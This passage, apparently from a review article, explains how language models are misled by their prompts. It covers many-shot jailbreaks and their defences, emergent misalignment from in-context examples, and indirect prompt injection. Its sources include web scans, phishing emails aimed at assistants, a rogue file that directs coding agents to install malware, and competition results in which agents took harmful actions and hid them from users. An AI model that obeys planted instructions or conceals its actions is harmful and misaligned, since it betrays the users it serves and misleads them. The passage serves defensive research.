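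### Bad examples and unrelated questions

So far, the examples and the final question have concerned the same kind of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bad examples in one narrow area would also affect answers to harmless questions about something else. Earlier research had found this effect after fine-tuning and called it emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer conflicts with the values the developer tried to teach, for example by encouraging harm.

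The effect appeared in all four model families tested: Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough to produce misaligned answers. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

In the Bayesian account, this could happen if the examples raise the probability of a general kind of speaker as well as a narrow task. Someone who repeatedly gives bad advice on one subject is more likely than average to give bad advice on another. This would explain why the effect is partial, because careless or harmful answers in one area are weak evidence about answers in other areas.

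Afonin and colleagues proposed that the models face a conflict between their safety training and their tendency to follow the context. Instructions to put safety first reduced misaligned answers, and instructions to put the context first increased them. Both results fit the hypothesis, although an instruction to be safe might reduce bad answers whatever their cause.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that misalignment rose when the prompt presented harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but the same kind of content was not sufficient to raise it when presented as evidence to consult. The effect also depended on the model, the content and where in the conversation the messages came from. A model can therefore treat some harmful text as information about the world instead of a pattern for its own answers. The odds calculation leaves this out because it gives every example the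 same ratio, whatever its role in the prompt.

### Can training weaken the effect of each example?

The most pessimistic reading of the 2024 results is that safety training can increase the number of examples a jailbreak needs but can never flatten the learning curve. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. (Panickssery had also worked on the study by Anil and colleagues.) They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained many examples of bad behaviour followed by a good answer, and others were ordinary conversations or number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

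This training did change the slope, which corresponds to the exponent in the power law. For insults, it went from −0.013 to +0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more probable. On one set of harmful requests, the slope became flatter but remained negative. Two other language models judged the answers that the model gave after 48 examples, or after 28 for the third set of harmful requests:

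| Examples in the prompt | Appropriate answers before training | Appropriate answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78–79% | 96% |

Removing role tags from the user's text before the model reads it also helped, and worked best in combination with the training.

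The training did little measured harm to ordinary in-context learning. In one test, the model had to work out from up to 64 examples how to turn a series of zeros and ones into the words "even" and "odd". It did this as well after training as before. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard test of conversation did not change significantly.

The training did change the model's answers in long, harmless conversations. Both judges preferred the original model's answers 53% of the time, while one preferred the trained model's 22% of the time and the other 18%. Neither version gave truly inappropriate answers, and Ackerman and Panickssery attributed the preference to a change in style that more varied training data might prevent.

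These results refute the claim that fine-tuning can move only the intercept, but they do not show that the protection lasts in a much longer prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery used a context window of 8,192 tokens and tested the model on about as many examples as it had seen in training. Anil and colleagues had trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, which is a harder test of whether the protection extends to longer prompts. For the set of harmful requests on which the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, in a prompt four times as long as the window but far shorter than current models can read.

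The test of ordinary learning was also narrow. The zeros and ones do not conflict with anything the model learned in safety training, and the training data included similar puzzles. A more informative test would use legitimate examples that require a model to depart from its usual behaviour, such as a set of labels with unusual meanings.

In terms of the theorem, this kind of training reduces $\beta$, the evidence each sentence supplies. If training could stop bad examples from being evidence about how the model itself should answer, the theorem would no longer apply, even if the model could still produce bad answers.

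### Defences that leave the weights alone

A developer can also add text to the prompt to defend against the attack. Anil and colleagues reported that placing examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 bad examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but the researchers did not measure whether the warnings worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

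Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single example of a refusal after the user's question. On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 58.0%. With the refusal at the end, the success rate stayed very low as the number of the attack's examples rose from 32 to 256.

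They compared this with two defences that retrain the model, MTSA and MUSE:

| Defence for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Success rate of the attack | Average score on seven tests of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 33.9 |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 31.3 |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 32.1 |
| One added refusal | 4.2% | 33.6 |

MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 9% to 28% on one test, while the added refusal left it at about 9%. Two of the seven tests require reading long documents, and the added refusal hardly changed scores on these. None of the seven separately measured how well the model learns from harmless demonstrations.

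GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more resistant. Without any added defence, the same kind of attack succeeded about 10% of the time on each. Larger models may learn faster from bad examples than smaller ones in the same family, but differences in training between developers can outweigh this.

The simple odds calculation doesn't easily explain why a single refusal works, because one good example would cancel only one bad one. Chen and colleagues, following Dherin and colleagues, interpret the bad examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They argue that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training has already taught the model to respond to many harmful requests in the same way. The refusal's position also matters, which fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that, with mixed labels, the most recent examples had more influence than earlier ones.

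## Why do models obey text they were only meant to read?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page's author has added a line asking any AI that summarises it to write in verse. The added line is a prompt injection, and if the model writes the summary in verse, it has followed a stranger's instruction as though it came from someone it serves.

The request for verse is an indirect injection, because its author never uses the assistant and only writes text the assistant later reads. In a direct injection, the person using an application overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a visitor to a translation service might type an instruction in the box meant for the text to translate, and the model might follow it instead of translating it.

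Injections differ from false documents and jailbreaks in what goes wrong:

| Kind of text | Example | What goes wrong if it works |
|---|---|---|
| False document | The page states that tomatoes need no water | The model does the user's task but repeats a false claim |
| Prompt injection | The page's author asks for verse | The model takes part of its task from a stranger |
| Jailbreak | A user talks the model into giving dangerous advice | The model does what its developer taught it to refuse |

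The categories can overlap, since a hidden instruction can also ask for something harmful. But the request for verse is a problem only because of who wrote it. It makes no false claim and asks for nothing dangerous, so neither fact-checking nor refusal training would stop it.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a September 2022 blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text into French, would instead follow an instruction inside the text, even if the prompt warned that the text might contain such instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with first describing the wider problem, in which the instruction arrives in material that an application retrieves.

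### Where a model gets its task

The same failure can happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated email program with Phi-3, a Microsoft model, and instructed it to summarise the user's emails and never act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked the user to confirm that the email had arrived. The model sent the confirmation, although the user had only asked for a summary.

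A conventional email program has separate code for summarising and sending, and the text of a message cannot switch it from one to the other. A language model uses the same weights for both and takes its task from the prompt, which also contains the email. Attention has no separate channel for the email's text, so a request in the email can change the task.

Requests in a text strongly influence a model's output because of how the model was trained. In ordinary documents, a response often comes right after a request, so a model that predicts text well tends to continue a request with a response. Post-training then rewards the model for following instructions, which may come from the developer at the start of the prompt or from the user much later.

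People ask assistants to answer the questions in an email or to install a program by following its manual, so a model could not solve the problem by ignoring every instruction outside the user's own message. Whether it should carry out a sentence in the manual or summarise it depends on the conversation, and the model has to work this out from the rest of the prompt.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

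Willison compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it as part of the command.

Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which leaves a gap for the name:

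```
select * from users where username = ?
```

The program sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one input for instructions and others for data. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, but instructions in the data field could still override the intended ones. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that a reliable separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the existing architecture.

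In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning by David C, its technical director for platforms research, against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

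Role tags reproduce only part of the database remedy. A well-built system prevents a web page from creating them, but the model still has to learn what they mean. The data also has to influence the output much more than it does in a database. To look up a username, a database only has to compare it with stored values, whereas almost every word in a summary of a web page should depend on the page.

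David C prefers to describe the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions to do what they are not allowed to do themselves. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable to some extent, so developers should limit the damage it can do. Google's security team takes a similar view, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. These are experienced judgements about current models, and they do not rule out a future design that could enforce the distinction between instructions and text the model should only read.

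### Measuring the separation

"No inherent distinction" does not mean that models treat all text alike, because training can teach them to respond differently to instructions and data. Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well they do so. Let *g* be a model with one input for instructions and another for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, called a probe. The separation score is the average difference between the model's answers when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instructions:

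$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions of answers are, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. If a model pastes its two inputs together, it receives the text *s*, *x*, *d* in both cases, so its answers have the same distribution and its score is zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues used probes with a telltale answer. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question instead of classifying it with the rest of the text. The practical score is:

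$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{items with the word only when the probe is in the instructions}}{\text{all items with the word when the probe is in the instructions}}$$

They ran nine models on 9,160 such items. They put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, then tried three remedies: an explicit prompt that marked the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, an automatic search for up to 20 extra tokens that would improve separation when added to the prompt, and fine-tuning. The added tokens helped little, raising average separation by about 7 percentage points in the seven models on which the researchers could try them. Five of the models show the range of results with the explicit prompt and with fine-tuning:

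| Model | Separation, no remedy | With an explicit prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% |

The first column probably makes the models look worse than they are. Developers train models to answer users, so a model that answers a question in the user's message is behaving normally. GPT-4's large improvement suggests that it could often tell the two apart once the prompt made the difference clear. However, GPT-4 also helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage.

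A high separation score can also hide a loss of ability. Gemma 2B answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were in its instructions, so its separation score of 73.2% is less impressive than it looks. Fine-tuning Llama 3 cut the share of probes it answered when they were in its instructions from 86.0% to 51.6%. Across the seven models that the researchers could fine-tune, average separation rose from 37.5% to 95.5%, while this measure of usefulness fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a change in architecture, and *ASIDE* (2025) used their score to test one.

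Even 95.3% would be low for a security barrier. GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes in the data, and the probes were harmless questions that nobody had designed to get past it. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is:

$$1 - 0.953^{50} \approx 91\%$$

### Text that sounds like another role

The separation score measures only what a model writes, so it can't show why a model follows an instruction from a web page. The model may have misidentified the instruction as the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) examined models' internals to find out which of these happens.

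Unlike the probes of Zverev and colleagues, those trained by Ye and colleagues are small classifiers that read a model's intermediate vectors. In real conversations, text with a user tag usually sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn the style and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put each passage inside the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical in all five versions, a probe could succeed only by detecting the effect of the tags.

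For a token with intermediate vector $h_t$, the probe gives each role *r* a probability:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}}$$

The training of the probe sets the numbers $w_r$ and $b_r$ for each role, while the language model itself does not change.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran the same conversation through the model three times with different tags and averaged the probability of the "reasoning" role over the passages that the model had originally written as reasoning:

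| Tags around the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

In the third version, the same passages averaged only 2% for the "user" role, even though they were tagged as user text. The model's internal signal for "this is my reasoning" therefore responded to how the text sounded and hardly at all to its tags.

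A second test came closer to an indirect injection. Ye and colleagues took text that real users had written in 200 conversations and put it inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. In four open models, the average probability of the "user" role was 84–100% with the correct tags and still 76–88% with tool tags. The probability of the "tool" role never exceeded 20%.

They also tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same, varied the text around it, and measured how strongly the command registered as coming from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest readings and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The relation was still strong in a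 statistical model that allowed for the type of surrounding text, where a 10-point rise in the reading multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

### What the probes can and cannot prove

These experiments give good evidence that style and role tags affect the same internal signal. The probes learned from tags alone, so they would not be expected to respond to style unless the model represents the two similarly. The signal also predicted which attempts were likely to succeed before the model wrote anything.

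Showing that the signal causes the model to obey is harder. Ye and colleagues changed the text, which can affect many things in the network. Some surrounding text might raise the probe's reading and separately make the command more persuasive. A more direct test would change only the signal, as Todd and colleagues did when they added function vectors to a model.

A linear probe can also miss information. The model might record the true source in another part of the vector, or recover it by attending to the tag. Comparing two of the models suggests that something the probe does not measure affects whether injections succeed. User text inside tool tags registered as "user" at 88% in gpt-oss-20b and 85% in the larger gpt-oss-120b, yet ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts on the smaller model and no more than 2% on the larger one. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised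 attack patterns, which would not protect against a new kind of attack. That is plausible, but the larger model could also be using information about the source that the probes cannot detect.

The signal for the system role depended more on position than on style. Untagged text near the start of a prompt registered as system text, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens later scored only about 5% on that signal. In 160 prompts where the system and user instructions conflicted, the two signals helped predict which one gpt-oss-20b would follow. The prediction scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for one based on token count.

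### Hidden instructions on the open web

Laboratory tests show how a model might respond to a planted instruction, but not how often it will encounter one. In April 2026, Google's *AI threats in the wild* reported on scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for known patterns, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and then had people check them.

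Many of the instructions were pranks, such as an invisible line telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted a summary to include useful context, some wanted assistants to promote their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. A smaller number of the instructions were meant to steal data or delete files. Google found that this malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it considered most of the attempts unsophisticated. It gave no absolute number, and the archive leaves out most social media.

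Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the archive's October 2025 edition and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, which they sorted by apparent aim. Some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
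|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secret information | 13 |

Most of these instructions came from the sites' own operators, and human visitors would not see 87% of them. They also tended to last. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. The search looked for known English phrases, so it would have missed instructions with unusual wording. It would also have missed pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors.

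Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models did so most often, in 8% of trials with plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% when the page kept its HTML code. The code may help a model notice that a line is hidden, but part of the difference arose because some HTML pages were too long for the models to process. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

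### When obedience is common

ICML, a machine-learning conference, found rates much higher than 1.6% when it used injection to enforce its own rules, which suggests that models have not mostly learned to ignore instructions in documents. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers added text invisible to human readers to every submitted paper, instructing any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

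In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken their agreement. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the NeurIPS conference also used hidden prompts, and that some researchers objected.

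The two studies used different models and documents, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the kind of instruction probably affects the rates too. Many of the web injections tell a model to drop its task and produce nonsense, which is easy to recognise as out of place. An instruction to add two phrases to a review fits the task of writing the review, so it is harder to recognise as suspicious. A low success rate for crude injections is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from instructions that fit its task.

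### From planted text to attacks

Later reports in 2026 describe criminals with clearer aims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's scans with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggested organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

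Attackers can reach a particular person's assistant more directly by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes messages that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each contained an ordinary lure for the reader and a hidden instruction for an assistant that summarises the inbox. Even if the reader overlooked the message, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

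Counts of planted instructions measure attempts but don't show how much damage they caused. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes one attack that did reach a customer's computer. The company Forever Security found a file there that looked like engineering notes but directed coding agents to install malicious software and hand over login credentials. It reported stopping the attack before any significant harm, and could reproduce it with both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers use this type of file to give their agents standing instructions, so the agents were designed to follow it. Forever Security therefore saw no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, even though an attacker had written the file.

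## Are better in-context learners easier to mislead?

If models are vulnerable to bad input because they learn from their prompts, a model that learns more from its prompt should be easier to mislead, other things being equal. Some earlier results fit this prediction. Larger models generally followed flipped labels more closely, and within a model family they often gave harmful answers after fewer bad examples. But on real web pages, small models followed planted instructions most often.

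Prompt injection allows a broader test, because researchers have measured it on models from GPT-2 to some of the strongest of 2026.

### Early signs

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, one of which tested prompt injection. The prompt contained an instruction to repeat or capitalise each sentence the model received, a warning not to follow any instructions in those sentences, and several worked examples. The final sentence was itself an instruction, for example to translate a word into Spanish, and the correct response was to repeat or capitalise it.

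McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss on the correct response in several series of models. The smallest models had a high loss because they could not do the copying task. In every series, the loss fell as training compute increased to about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, then rose. By a common estimate, training GPT-3 took about 300 times as many operations. The large models with the highest loss had been further trained to follow instructions. The curve fits the prediction, since the models first became able to learn the copying task from the examples and then also began to respond to the planted instruction.

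The evidence has two weaknesses. First, loss can rise because a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even if it doesn't give more of them. Second, larger models relied less on the prompt in some of the contest's other tasks, so a model's size is a poor measure of how much it learns from its prompt. In one task that redefined familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest.

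Trends from this period also did not reliably predict how larger models would perform. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 winning tasks, performance got worse as models grew, then improved in still larger models.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern on its benchmark, BIPIA, where attacks that hid instructions in outside content succeeded more often against more capable models.

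### Following an instruction and carrying it out

A planted instruction to transfer money does no harm if the model cannot operate the banking tool. The success rate of an attack therefore combines two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{follows}) \times P(\text{completes} \mid \text{follows})$$

Suppose a weak model tries to follow 60% of planted instructions but completes only 30% of those it tries, so 18% of attacks succeed. If a stronger model tries to follow only 30% but completes 90% of those, 27% of attacks succeed. The stronger model looks more exposed, although it tries to follow planted instructions half as often.

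*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test of agents, can be used to check for this. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, set in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging applications. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the model each attacker's task as a direct request from the user. In the invented example, dividing the rate at which each model completes the attacker's tasks under attack by its rate on direct requests would recover the 60% and the 30%. The correction is only approximate for real models, because a task may be harder in the middle of another one.

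### Thirteen models in one competition

Public competitions compare models under more similar conditions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large one for agents, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan then worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies on a competition about indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

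Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code file, and could see the agent's conversation up to that point. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The platform hid the models' names. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

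Every model failed at least some of the time, but the rates varied widely:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with general capability, measured by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation of −0.31 was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data therefore rule out a strong tendency for more capable models to be more vulnerable, but not a weak one.

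The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues note that the earlier agent competition led to the same conclusion.

Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the most resistant, which is the opposite of the prediction. But part of this difference arose because, in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's reply also concealed it. When Haiku took the harmful action, its reply concealed it 41.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the overall rates by these figures suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in roughly 3% of attempts and Opus in roughly 2%, so the models differed more in how often they concealed the action than in how often they took it. These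 rates are estimates because a few scenarios tested only the action or only the reply.

Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. The resistant models seem to share a weakness with the rest, but exploiting it takes a better attack. Across the set, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

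Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has added a public bug bounty for injections against commercial agents.

### One attempt and many

An attacker who plants an instruction can usually try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

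If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The measured rate rises much more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if each attempt had a 23% chance in 79% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rate would be 18% after one attempt and 79% after 200. The rate after many attempts therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios have any weakness, while the rate after one attempt also depends on how easy each weakness is to exploit.

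The competition showed the same difference. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for repeated attempts on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks collected from Gray Swan's competitions. At least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that 0.7% of attacks on Gray Swan's injection benchmark succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

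| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
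| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 0.7% | Help Net Security |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 0% | Help Net Security |

These figures don't show whether Argon is more resistant than Astra. If all scenarios were equally hard, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% for one attempt, slightly below Argon's rate. If instead Astra failed every time in a few scenarios and never in the others, its rate for one attempt would also be 8.5%. The comparison depends on how many attempts Argon's figure covers and whether both companies used the same version of the benchmark.

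The setting can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but failed often when it used a screen. In the competition, attacks also succeeded less often against coding agents (2.5%) than against agents that used other tools (4.8%). The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may resemble the models' safety training more closely.

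### Capability and defensive training rise together

Newer models are usually more capable, but they have also had more training against injection. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing automatically generated injections to teach it to continue with the user's request. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, one attack that repeatedly revises its own text succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

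OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Some of this improvement may be due to using the same attacker in training and testing, but Astra's better result on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that the training also helped against other attackers.

Anthropic's results improved too. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the success rate of adaptive injections in coding tasks fell from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models.

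Capability and defensive training changed together in each of these comparisons, so the falling rates do not isolate the effect of greater capability. More capable models may be easier to mislead before this training but learn more from it, which could hide the effect that McKenzie and colleagues saw. They may also be better at recognising that an instruction in a document does not come from the user.

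Newer models are not always more resistant to attack. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two models' resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and then adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack from injections, but the decline is a reason not to assume that the recent trend in injection rates will continue in future models.

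Differences between tests make the trend harder to interpret. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attacker who does not know the user's conversation and must write one injection that works across many conversations. Gray Swan's participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so their success rates are probably higher than an attacker without this information would achieve in the same number of attempts.

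The models' settings varied even within the competition. Most ran with written reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. When Dziemian and colleagues later tested Kimi K2 both ways, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. If reasoning also helps Haiku resist attacks, switching it off would widen the gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models.

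### A comparison that would isolate in-context learning

None of these competitions or system cards measures how the ability to learn from a prompt affects exposure. GPQA Diamond is a poor proxy for that ability, because a model can answer many science questions from parametric knowledge. A better proxy would be how quickly a model learns an arbitrary mapping from examples, as in the tests with abstract labels, or how well it applies an unfamiliar manual, as in CL-bench.

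The models would also need the same post-training, and the attacks should not have appeared in any model's training. The planted tasks would have to be simple enough for the weakest model to complete when a user asks directly. Researchers could then check whether the models that learn more from their prompts also follow more planted instructions.

Comparing models from one developer isolates the effect of in-context learning ability better than comparing models across the whole market, but the models still differ in other ways. For example, gpt-oss-120b resisted injections better than the smaller gpt-oss-20b in tests by Ye and colleagues, but it may only have memorized more attack patterns.

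A more controlled experiment could start with two models like the normal and copying-deprived ones of Şahin and colleagues. Researchers could train both identically to follow instructions, then test them with the same injections. If the copying-deprived model followed planted instructions less often but still followed the user's as reliably as the normal model, the two behaviors would depend on copying to different degrees. If it followed both less often, the same mechanism would probably be contributing to both. But the copying-deprived model still learned many tasks from demonstrations, so a null result would provide little evidence about the rest of in-context learning.

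## Can a model be taught which text to follow?

The aim is to train a model to use information from any text in its prompt but follow instructions only from the people it works for. Suppose a user receives this email from a colleague: "The meeting has moved to three o'clock. Please forward the agenda to Sam." If the user asks an assistant for a summary, the assistant should report the new time and mention the request, without forwarding anything. If the user asks it to do whatever the email requires, it should forward the agenda.

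Developers have tried to achieve this through training, inside the network, in the prompt and in the program around the model.

### Training a model to rank its sources

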